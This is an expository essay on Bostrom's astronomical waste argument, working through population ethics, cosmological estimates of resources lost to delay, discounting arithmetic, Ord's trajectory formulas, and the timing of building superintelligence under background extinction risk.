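# The Astronomical Waste Argument: Why Some Total Utilitarians Put Safety Before Speed

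## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the astronomical waste argument in 2003. It is about how much the distant future should weigh in decisions people make now. Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and an advanced civilization could one day use it to support an enormous number of happy lives. Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as much happiness in the world as possible should therefore care most about whether humanity survives to settle space at all. He agreed that delay would mean fewer happy lives, which gives such a person a reason to want humanity to spread quickly, but he thought survival mattered more.

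In ordinary words, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. With advanced enough technology, the stars within our reach could support a vast number of people living good lives.
2. Until someone settles space, those resources burn away unused, so every year of delay means good lives that nobody gets to live.
3. If an extra good life makes the world better, this loss is huge, and bringing settlement forward by even a second seems to do more good than almost anything else a person could try.
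4. But settlement may never happen. Humanity could die out first, or fall for good into some condition that rules it out.
5. Failing forever costs far more than arriving late, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.
6. So someone who wants the largest expected number of good lives should first raise the chance that settlement ever happens, and worry about its date afterwards.

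The paper takes up seven pages of *Utilitas*, a journal of utilitarian philosophy, and has four parts. Bostrom first estimates that each second of delay in settling space loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even by his most cautious count. He then explains why a utilitarian should treat this as a real loss, which seems to favor haste. In the third part, he considers the risk that humanity never settles space at all, and concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed. The last part is about people who care morally only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, speed still matters a good deal.

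### The ideas the argument uses

The "waste" in the title is an opportunity cost, meaning the value someone gives up by using a resource in one way or by not using it. A landlord who leaves a flat empty for a year loses a year's rent, even without spending anything. When starlight goes unused, it is much less obvious who loses, because the people who would have benefited never exist. Whether there is any loss at all depends on one's theory of value.

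Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding a happy life makes the world better. Suppose a couple could have a child who would be happy, and nobody else would be better or worse off either way. A total utilitarian thinks the world with the child is better by the amount of wellbeing in the child's life. Someone with a person-affecting view disagrees, because on that view an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If the couple stay childless, there is no child for whom this is bad.

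Total utilitarianism is one of a family of impersonal views, which also count the value of lives that may or may not come into existence depending on what we do. Derek Parfit (1984) discusses a case in *Reasons and Persons* that shows the appeal of such views. A country uses up its natural resources, and this policy changes daily life so much that, after a few generations, different people are alive than would otherwise have been. They live in a poorer country, but they would never have existed without the policy, so it is worse for none of them. Most of us still want to say that something has gone wrong, which someone with an impersonal view can easily do. But as Parfit points out, total utilitarianism also implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population that flourishes. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and found no theory that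 avoided it without creating other problems.

The argument also relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one rescue plan is certain to save ten people, and another has a one-in-ten chance of saving two hundred and otherwise saves nobody, the expected numbers saved are ten and twenty, so an expected-value maximizer picks the second plan. Bostrom needs expected value because people can at most make extinction less likely, not guarantee that it won't happen.

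Discounting means counting later goods for less than earlier ones, usually at a fixed yearly rate. At 5 percent a year, one life saved today counts as much as about 39 billion lives saved 500 years from now, so hardly anything that happens in other star systems could matter to a decision made today.

The last idea is existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war that killed everyone would qualify, but a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not, because humanity could eventually recover. Some futures without mass death also qualify, because Bostrom includes the case where human life goes on but its development stops for good. For example, humanity would suffer an existential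 catastrophe if it gave up advanced technology forever and lived on Earth in reasonable comfort until the planet became uninhabitable. Bostrom uses "safety" in the later paper to mean the probability that settlement eventually happens, which nobody can raise by stopping technology altogether.

### Who has to accept it

Bostrom addresses the paper to utilitarians, but he thinks many other people should accept its conclusion too. Lost lives are still lost value to someone who believes that a good life consists of deep relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, with pleasure only a part of it. Bostrom's argument requires that value adds up across people, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy, and that goods do not count for less because they come later. He also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he calls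 a weak assumption because people commonly think even present lives are.

Bostrom then loosens both of the main conditions. Perhaps diversity is part of what makes a world good, and perhaps each further billion people adds less of it than the last. Bostrom thinks the argument still works as long as some significant component of the good keeps adding up. This seems right, but not every view meets that condition. On one view that Parfit examined, there is an upper limit to the value that the quantity of happiness can have in any one period, so most of the lives in Bostrom's estimate would add nothing. Parfit rejected this view because a matching limit on the badness of suffering would be absurd, and limiting only the value of happiness also leads to absurd results. His objection is a reason to accept Bostrom's condition, though a reader could also take it as a sign of how hard it is to find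 any theory of population that avoids such results.

Bostrom says that the conclusion could survive "some degree" of time discounting, but he does not name a rate. Even a low constant rate makes a large difference. Without discounting, Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, it is worth a delay of only about one year, because each year of delay reduces the present value of everything after it by about 1 percent. The argument therefore works only if the discount rate is very low or falls toward zero further into the future. Most utilitarians would not object to this limit, since they commonly regard it as a mistake to discount wellbeing merely because it lies in the future. Bostrom adds in a footnote that they might have to compromise on this if our actions could affect infinitely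 many people, a possibility he sets aside.

### Parfit's two wars

The idea that extinction is uniquely bad is older than the paper. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he supposes, see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors could still go on to have the rest of human history. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the whole of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second.

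Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would destroy nearly all possible happiness. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already called extinction the greatest conceivable crime. Parfit also expected agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, since the greatest achievements in all of these probably lie ahead. Bostrom relies on much the same observation when he claims that his argument should appeal to more than utilitarians.

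*Astronomical Waste* does not cite Parfit, but later philosophers have discussed the two together. *High risk, low reward*, a critique of the priority on existential risk, opens its discussion with Parfit's two wars and cites Bostrom's paper among the works that describe what the second war would destroy. Parfit's example, however, concerns a billion years on Earth and includes no loss from delay, so it gives no reason to hurry.

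### The cost of waiting

The idea that delay causes a loss came to Bostrom from astronomy. In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, Milan Ćirković (2002) set out to show that discoveries about the universe as a whole could affect what people ought to do now. He imagines a civilization that wants to maximize the total number of moments of conscious experience it will ever contain. At first its astronomers believe that it can keep gathering energy from an ever larger volume of space forever, so nobody feels any urgency. Then they discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. This means the civilization can never reach anything beyond a certain distance, and cannot cool its computers below a certain temperature without using energy. The total is therefore finite, and a late start makes it smaller. Observations in the late 1990s suggested that the expansion of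 our own universe is accelerating too.

Ćirković went on to estimate how much a century's delay would lose in our own region of space. He took the energy that its stars radiate in that time, worked out how much computing it could have powered, and converted the result into human lifetimes. Bostrom cites the estimate on his first page but replaces it with two lower ones, because he thinks it is too generous to assume that a civilization could have put all of the lost energy to good use.

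Ćirković and Bostrom also treat the risk of extinction differently. Ćirković says it makes his figure too low, because a civilization that has not yet spread is easier to wipe out, so waiting does more harm than the lost starlight alone. He closes with a warning against an "overly conservative approach" to settling space. Bostrom treats the same risk as the first concern. Both could be right, since spreading out could make a civilization safer even if a careless rush towards the necessary technology might destroy it. But Ćirković's paper would probably leave a reader wanting to go faster.

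### The transhumanist case for haste

Some transhumanists already wanted to hurry. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and since the 1990s they had been debating how soon a "Singularity" might come. Many of them used the word to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning against creating it, was then among the most impatient for it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, a message announcing two new essays, offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, the charter of a mailing list, described the members' shared aim in nearly the same words.

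The moral reasons appear most fully in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a kind of manifesto. "Every day, 150,000 humans die," Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage about wanting to end death, poverty and cruelty altogether. He also considered putting the Singularity off to a later generation, but objected that for many people already alive this would mean "certain death by old age". He added that his grandparents were all still living and that he wanted them to stay alive.

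Yudkowsky had another argument for speed that did not depend on the daily death toll. He thought somebody would eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, most likely one based on nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom). He argued that the superintelligence should come first because it might at least have a conscience, and he called haste humanity's best chance of survival.

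Bostrom names no transhumanist as an opponent in his paper, and he cites several writers popular in the movement, including Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, only for estimates and forecasts. But the paper works as a reply to anyone who argued for haste from the number of people dying. Bostrom grants that delay loses far more than 150,000 lives a day, then shows that a total utilitarian who accepts the larger figure should still put safety first. The remaining years of Yudkowsky's grandparents still count in this calculation, but they weigh very little next to the chance of losing the whole future. Giving them more weight would require moving towards a person-affecting view.

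None of this refutes the argument from superweapons. If an early superintelligence really would lower the total risk of extinction, then by Bostrom's own rule, it should be built early. He had said something similar in *Existential Risks* in 2002, writing that it was desirable to get superintelligence early because it would help with other dangers, and because humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether to slow any technology down. Bostrom wanted to hold back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but Yudkowsky opposed any attempt to suppress a technology's development, including nanotechnology, because he expected the work to pass to rogue states and terrorists.

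## How much value is said to be lost by delay?

Bostrom calculated the loss twice, once for people living as computer simulations and once for people with ordinary bodies. Both calculations cover only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. Multiplying that by the number of people each star could support gives the number who could be alive at once, which is easily converted into the number of potential lives lost for each second of delay.

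| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Computing power per star | 10⁴² operations a second | – |
| Computing power per brain | 10¹⁷ operations a second | – |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

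Bostrom does not say so, but he must be assuming that a life lasts a hundred years when he converts the number of people alive at once into lives per century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, and dividing by that gives the last row. Bostrom rounds the first result up to 10²⁹, which is about three times too high, and describes the second as "over" 10¹³, which is about three times too low. Neither difference matters much, since he only needs the numbers to be huge.

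Ćirković's estimate for the same region was far larger, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. It assumed that a civilization could use all the energy that stars waste. Bostrom did not make this assumption because he wanted a lower bound, a number that the true loss almost certainly exceeds. His figure for simulated people is a hundred million times smaller than Ćirković's and is based only on machines that someone had at least outlined.

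### Where the inputs come from

Bostrom took his estimate of a star's computing power from "Matrioshka Brains", a 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury about enormous computers powered by stars. Such a computer would require molecular nanotechnology, for which Bostrom cites Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He cites Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and an earlier paper of his own for the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. He notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec gives a lower figure, which would mean more minds per star. He adds that simulating a person's surroundings convincingly should not take much more computing power than simulating the brain.

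A rough check suggests that Bradbury's number is at least physically possible. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 10⁴² operations a second would leave about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for each operation. This is more than 100,000 times the minimum for one bit at room temperature. An operation may erase many bits, and most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but the margin is large.

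Bostrom gives no source for his figure of ten billion biological people per star, which amounts to one rather crowded Earth around each. Many stars probably have no planet like Earth, so most of these people would need artificial places to live.

The argument holds even if all of these numbers are far off. If a brain needed a million times more computing power than Bostrom thought, each second of delay would still lose more than 10²² simulated lives. Some of his other assumptions have no such margin for error, such as the assumption that simulated brains would have conscious experiences. If they wouldn't, the larger estimate falls to zero. This is why Bostrom also gives the biological estimate, which is lower by a factor of 10¹⁵.

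The estimate also assumes that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom expects this partly because people commonly think present lives are, and partly because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to do so. If most of the lives were miserable, the same multiplication would measure the harm done by settling space, and delay would be a benefit.

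### Getting there

Both estimates depend on someone being able to cross the distances involved, and Bostrom's paper doesn't explain how. Two of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later proposed a way in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They argue that a civilization able to travel between stars could also send probes to every galaxy within reach, using only a tiny share of its resources. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform.

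The plan starts on Mercury, with one square kilometer of solar panels. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where other machines turn it into mirrors around the Sun. The mirrors send back more power for more mining, so the work speeds up, and Mercury is gone in about 31 years. Electromagnetic guns or something similar then launch probes that fly to their target galaxies without stopping at stars on the way. Each probe carries a rocket for slowing down and a small machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg guess that this machine could weigh 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns.

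How far the probes can travel depends on their rockets, because a faster probe is harder to stop. With nuclear fission, they could travel at half the speed of light and reach about 116 million galaxies. Fusion would allow 80 percent of light speed and 760 million galaxies, and antimatter 99 percent and about 4 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg send two probes to each galaxy, or forty at the highest speed, where a collision with a speck of dust could destroy one. Even the version that needs the most energy takes only six hours of the Sun's output. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, their upper limit, the launches would take up to about 11,000 years of the Sun's output, which is still very little time compared with the life of a galaxy.

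This is good evidence that energy would not be the obstacle, but weaker evidence that anyone could build the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that showing a machine is compatible with known physics is much easier than showing that people could plausibly make it. They say their fission rocket is perhaps their least cautious assumption, because a small loss of efficiency would make it far heavier. The probes would also have to work after drifting for millions or even billions of years. They would carry no passengers, so Bostrom's biological people would have to be created from cells or stored data on arrival, or travel in much heavier and slower ships.

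### How much slips out of reach

Bostrom chose a small region to keep his estimate conservative. Travel is possible in principle out to a much greater distance, beyond which accelerating expansion carries galaxies away too fast for even light to catch them. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calls the region within this limit the affectable universe and gives its radius as 16.5 billion light years. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives nearly the same figure, 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can see, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* (2003) estimated that our radio signals would eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

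Ord counts about five times as many galaxies as Armstrong and Sandberg do for their fastest probes. They included only bright galaxies, and their probes coast, so the expansion of space slows the probes down. A craft that stopped occasionally and accelerated again would get further. At half the speed of light, it could reach half of Ord's radius, covering an eighth of his volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies.

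The affectable universe has at least a hundred million times as many stars as the Virgo Supercluster. Multiplying Bostrom's estimated losses by the same factor would be too simple, though, because no civilization could occupy all of that universe at once. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of its galaxies would take about 30 billion years.

The limit also moves inward by about one light year every year, putting about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord points out that this is thousands of stars every second. The yearly loss is a tiny share of the whole, about one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 percent. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our own Local Group would be left.

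Three galaxies are an immense loss by any ordinary standard, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the proportion lost is what matters. This seems right for a total utilitarian deciding how to use a year, because other uses of the year would also change the total by some proportion. For example, Ord thinks a year of further research would be worth the wait if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion.

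These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy driving the universe's accelerating expansion keeps a constant density. Ord notes that some alternatives would give much the same result. But if the expansion stopped accelerating, a civilization could reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and delay would not put any permanently out of range.

### Whether unused starlight is wasted

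Bostrom's own figures are based on the light that stars give off before anyone is there to collect it, not on receding galaxies. He treats each second of delay as losing one second of life in a fully populated supercluster. This makes sense if starlight limits the population, because light that goes uncollected can't be collected later. Even then, a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a year's delay loses only about one part in ten billion of its light.

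The loss is smaller still if a civilization can use the matter in stars as well as their light. Ord notes that a star radiates less than 0.1 percent of its mass as light over its whole life, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. A civilization that could harvest energy from black holes would find almost all of its fuel still there even if it arrived late. It could then support nearly as many lives as if it had arrived on time, though those lives would come later.

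Perhaps a civilization should not even start using the fuel when it arrives. Ćirković, whose estimate Bostrom had replaced, later co-wrote a paper that gives a reason to wait. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that we see no aliens because old civilizations might be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, so computation takes less energy when the universe is colder. Empty space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A given amount of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. The mass of the Earth alone, converted to energy at that point, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today.

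Sandberg and colleagues expect the real gain to be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects cause memory errors that further cooling does not prevent. Space will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and by then the same energy would erase roughly 300 million times as many bits as it does now.

If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a civilization that owned the Virgo Supercluster today would leave most of it alone, so arriving a second late would not mean losing 10²⁹ lives. Delay would still put some galaxies out of reach, and some gas and stars would drift away or fall into black holes, but most of the loss Bostrom calculated would disappear. Far more lives would be at stake in the long run than he thought. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis strengthens the astronomical waste argument, because reducing risks early matters more when there is more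 to lose. It does strengthen the case for safety, but it also makes the case for speed much weaker.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that there is no reason to wait. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of a computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the background radiation of space, so the temperature of space mattered a great deal. But a civilization could put the disorder into any matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and the universe is full of such matter. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and push the disorder into the cold body until the two temperatures are equal. Each bit of order used up erases one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of space. Waiting would help only after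 the civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and made that matter as disordered as possible.

The reply seems convincing, and it supports Bostrom's idea that something is going to waste, because a star that nobody controls irreversibly turns order into disorder. It does not settle whether his estimate of the loss is right, which still depends on whether a civilization would have to live on starlight or could also use the rest of the star.

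### Whether someone else would use it

Another civilization might use the resources that humans leave unused. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the larger the region one considers, the less sure one can be that no other civilization will have settled much of it by the time we could get there. This is a further reason to count only one supercluster.

If settling galaxies is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg's plan suggests, somebody else should have done it already. They calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies. We see no sign of any. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, or it may usually destroy itself before it spreads. Settlement may also be much harder than they think, which would cast doubt on Bostrom's estimates too.

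The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors think other civilizations are still on their way. Their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021), starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. Advanced life probably needs several unlikely steps in a row, and the chance of completing them all rises steeply with time, so most advanced life should appear far in the future, on planets whose stars last much longer than the Sun. They explain our early arrival by proposing a deadline. Some civilizations, which they call grabby, spread fast, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only where they meet one another. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no new civilization can start out under an empty sky as ours did, so any species that sees an empty sky must have come early.

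To fit the model to what we know, Hanson and colleagues treat our date as typical of when grabby civilizations begin, and estimate the number of unlikely steps from the history of life on Earth. They infer that such civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we see no changed regions in the sky. At that speed, most of the civilizations near enough for us to see would already have reached us. They conclude that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, that each will end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

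Thirty million galaxies is less than a fifth of one percent of what Ord counts as reachable, so on this model most of the affectable universe will never be ours. Bostrom's figures still hold up surprisingly well. Hanson and colleagues put the average galaxy at about 100 million stars, so even the smallest territory in their range has about 10¹³ stars, the number Bostrom assumed for the Virgo Supercluster.

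The model is speculative, and its result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be easy to see. If it would be hard to see, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence of how much of space others have already taken. The result also depends on what we may infer from our own existence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly reason as if we were a random sample of the observers who actually exist. Treating us instead as a random sample of all possible observers favors universes with many inhabitants, so it usually leads people to expect more aliens.

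We would lose more by delaying if we had alien neighbors. If both sides expand at the same speed and stop where they meet, leaving a year later moves the border back by half a year's travel. With neighbors we would meet in a billion years, we would lose very roughly one part in 700 million of our territory for each year of delay, about seven times the rate at which galaxies move out of reach. But the neighbors would gain what we lost. A total utilitarian cares about happy aliens as much as happy humans, and would call this a waste only if the aliens created less value in those galaxies than we would have. Human extinction would also destroy less value than Bostrom's figures suggest if somebody else eventually settled the same stars and lived well there.

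## Why would safety matter more than speed?

Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He doesn't show how he reached that figure, but the calculation takes only a few lines.

Suppose that settlement, once it begins, creates the same amount of value every year until the stars run down. Let T be the number of years this would last if settlement began today, d the delay in years, and p the chance that settlement ever happens. The expected value of the future is then proportional to p(T − d). If a precaution raises p by an amount Δ but costs d years, it breaks even when

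(p + Δ)(T − d) = pT, which gives d = TΔ / (p + Δ).

If T is a billion years and the precaution raises p from 0.80 to 0.81, the break-even delay is about 12.3 million years. Since p + Δ can never be more than 1, a percentage point is always worth a delay of at least a hundredth of T, or ten million years here, which is presumably why Bostrom writes "over". A percentage point is worth more when the chance of success is lower. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.11 would be worth a delay of about 91 million years, because it would multiply the chance of success by 1.1.

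By the same formula, if p is 0.80, a year's delay is as bad as lowering the chance of ever settling space by a little less than one in a billion, or by about one in a billion if we include the galaxies that drift out of reach in the meantime. Bostrom goes further, claiming that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a total utilitarian should bring settlement forward by ten years even if doing so added a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. But nobody can estimate existential risk to twelve decimal places, and almost anything big enough to move the date of settlement by ten years could plausibly change the risk by far more than one in a trillion.

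### What discounting does to the exchange rate

Now suppose that we discount value at a constant yearly rate s. If the future is long, a delay of d years multiplies its whole value by e^(−sd). The precaution breaks even when (p + Δ)e^(−sd) = p, so

d = ln(1 + Δ/p) / s.

T has dropped out. At any ordinary discount rate it makes almost no difference whether civilization lasts ten thousand years or a billion, and the exchange rate collapses:

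| Yearly discount rate | Delay worth accepting to raise p from 0.80 to 0.81 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 million years |
| 0.0001 percent | 12,400 years |
| 0.01 percent | 124 years |
| 0.1 percent | 12.4 years |
| 1 percent | 1.2 years |
| 5 percent | 3 months |

Bostrom's remark that his conclusion can accommodate some discounting is therefore hard to accept for a constant rate. To keep the figure of ten million years, the rate would have to stay below about one part in two billion a year. Safety might still take priority over speed at a higher rate. At 1 percent, for example, a one-year pause that lowered the risk by five percentage points would still be worthwhile. But the priority would then depend on the details of each proposal. Someone would have to show that the pause lowered the risk by that much, and another proposal could fail to justify its delay.

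The remark is right if the discount rate falls to zero. Suppose we discount at 1 percent a year for the next 300 years and not at all after that. Everything after those 300 years then counts for about a twentieth of its full value, whether we put safety or speed first. If settlement begins after that period, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is again worth a delay of 12.3 million years.

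In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord finds that most of the reasons economists give for discounting do not apply to wellbeing itself. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so it makes sense to discount money if people are getting richer, but that is no reason to discount happiness. People may also prefer to have good things sooner, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations.

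The possibility that humanity won't be around is a better reason. Ord prefers to model that risk directly, since it can change over time and depends on what we do. But a permanent yearly risk of extinction would enter the formula exactly as s does. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, our percentage point would be worth about twelve years, so the figure of ten million years holds only if civilization becomes extremely safe at some point.

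### The future as an area under a curve

Bostrom compares only the chance of settlement and its date. Ord's chapter gives a more general way to compare changes to the far future. It uses a graph of the value of humanity at each moment over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and any change is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. This works for any theory on which value adds up over time, but not for one that judges history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

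Ord considers four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement moves the whole future earlier, as if history had skipped ahead by a year. A speed-up makes everything from now on happen faster, so that we achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain adds a fixed amount of value at every later moment, as saving a species might, if its existence is valuable in itself. An enhancement multiplies value at every later moment by the same factor. Better moral values might do this if they came to guide humanity permanently.

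In the table below, v₀ is value per year today, v_end is value per year at the end, v̄ is the average and T is again the length of the future. The last column gives an example in which humanity lasts a million years and value per year rises quickly from 1 unit to 100, then stays there. The whole future is then worth about 100 million units.

| Change | Ord's formula | Worth in the example |
|---|---|---|
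| Advancement of a years, fixed end date | (v_end − v₀) × a | 99 for one year |
| Advancement of a years, end date moves too | −v₀ × a | −1 for one year |
| Speed-up by a factor c, fixed end date | (v_end − v̄)(1 − 1/c)T | close to 0 for 1 percent |
| Speed-up by a factor c, end date moves too | −v̄(1 − 1/c)T | about −990,000 for 1 percent |
| Gain of g units a year | g × T | 100,000 for 0.1 units |
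| Enhancement by a factor k | (k − 1)v̄T | 1,000,000 for 1 percent |
| Survival chance multiplied by m | (m − 1)v̄T | 1,250,000 for a rise from 80 to 81 percent |

Any risk of dying out soon shrinks all of these values by the same proportion, so Ord leaves it out of the comparison.

The advancements are the only changes whose value does not depend on T. If humanity lasted a billion years, the gain, the enhancement and the extra safety would each be worth a thousand times as much, but the one-year advancement would still be worth 99. In the example, that advancement is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by that much would be far easier, since moving all of civilization ahead by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

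Speed-ups and enhancements look more competitive, but only if they are permanent, and most candidates probably aren't. Farming began independently in at least five places, so the first farmers may only have brought forward something that would have happened anyway. Many improvements in how well people live have the same problem, though Ord thinks better values could be an exception if they became locked in. On his formulas, a permanent enhancement would rival risk reduction. Extinction is clearly permanent because nobody can recover from it later.

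Advancements would be very valuable if value grew exponentially right up to the end, because moving everything forward by a year would make every later moment better by the same proportion. At 2 percent annual growth, the year would be worth about 2 percent of the whole future, more than the 1.25 percent from the extra safety in the table. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for very long. The value of a civilization spreading through space would grow at most in proportion to the volume it occupied, which increases with the cube of time. A year's advance would then add only about four parts in a million to the value of a million-year future.

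### When progress brings the end closer

The table has two rows for advancements because their value depends heavily on what finally ends humanity. Ord discusses this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a separate paper he wrote for the research organization Forethought. Economists usually reason that if life keeps getting better, a burst of progress that puts us a year ahead leaves everyone afterwards better off. Ord points out that they tend to assume the future never ends.

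If something outside our control ends humanity, such as the Sun burning out, then getting a year ahead replaces one year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which could be much higher. But if we invent something that kills us, or use up what we depend on, then getting a year ahead also brings that event forward by a year. We live through all the same later years, only sooner, and lose one year at today's quality. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

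Bostrom's version of delay mostly avoids this problem. Ord reads him as describing a temporary advancement, in which humanity reaches its full size sooner but the stars still burn out on the same date. The problem is more serious for people who want faster progress in general. Ord does not conclude that progress is bad, and says he would like to see someone repair the argument.

One possible repair uses his own formulas. If q is the chance that the end date is fixed, v₀ is the value of a year now, and v_end is the value of a year at the end, then the expected value of a year's advance is q × v_end − v₀. This is positive whenever q is greater than v₀/v_end. If the final years are ten times as good as today's, any chance above 10 percent is enough. On Bostrom's estimate of 10²³ biological people, a chance of less than one in ten trillion is enough, provided civilization is still near its full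 size at the end. So a total utilitarian with Bostrom's expectations should probably still welcome an advance that had no effect on risk, though it would be worth very little compared with a change in risk.

Whether speeding up progress is good also depends on whether the world today is good overall. Someone who thinks the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything good in the world today would be glad to skip a year of it, even if humanity's end came a year sooner. Others defend progress because they think a society that stops advancing starts to decay. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stasis, but this doesn't settle whether a society that is already advancing should go faster. He also gives little weight to the hope that technology will protect us from natural disasters, because the natural risk of extinction is very low and progress seems to be adding larger risks.

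He thinks a more promising reply is that getting a year ahead might let us skip a year's worth of danger. An advance could then be good even if every later danger also arrived a year earlier.

### When speed is itself safety

Whether moving faster lets us avoid a risk depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up for as long as we stay in a vulnerable condition. For example, every year that rival countries keep large nuclear arsenals ready to fire, there is some chance that they use them. Transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on a powerful new technology for the first time, and we face it once, whenever we take the step. Waiting adds to state risk, but it reduces transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer.

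Suppose that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would end all other existential risks if it worked as intended and kill everyone if it didn't. Until someone builds it, humanity faces a background extinction risk of λ a year. If p is the chance that superintelligence built now would work, we should keep waiting as long as p grows, relative to its current level, by more than λ a year. Once p grows more slowly than that, waiting adds more risk than it removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits this comparison to Binder (2021) and to Bostrom's recent work.

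Suppose the risk that superintelligence fails is 20 percent today and research cuts the remaining risk by about 10 percent each year. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait under the rule until the risk of failure is about 1 percent, which takes roughly 30 years. Its overall chance of success is then about 96 percent, compared with 80 percent if it had gone ahead at once. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, humanity should go ahead after only about eight years, at a 9 percent risk of failure. A government that feared for its own survival might put its background risk that high, and so accept a risk of failure that would be too high for humanity as a whole.

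The starlight lost by waiting barely affects this calculation. If the future lasts a billion years, that loss adds about one part in a billion a year to λ. With no background risk, a total utilitarian would wait about 170 years, until the risk of failure was about one in a hundred million. A discount rate also adds to λ. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a discount rate of 1 percent a year shortens the wait from 30 years to 7. Nearly all of a total utilitarian's reason not to wait forever therefore comes from the background risk.

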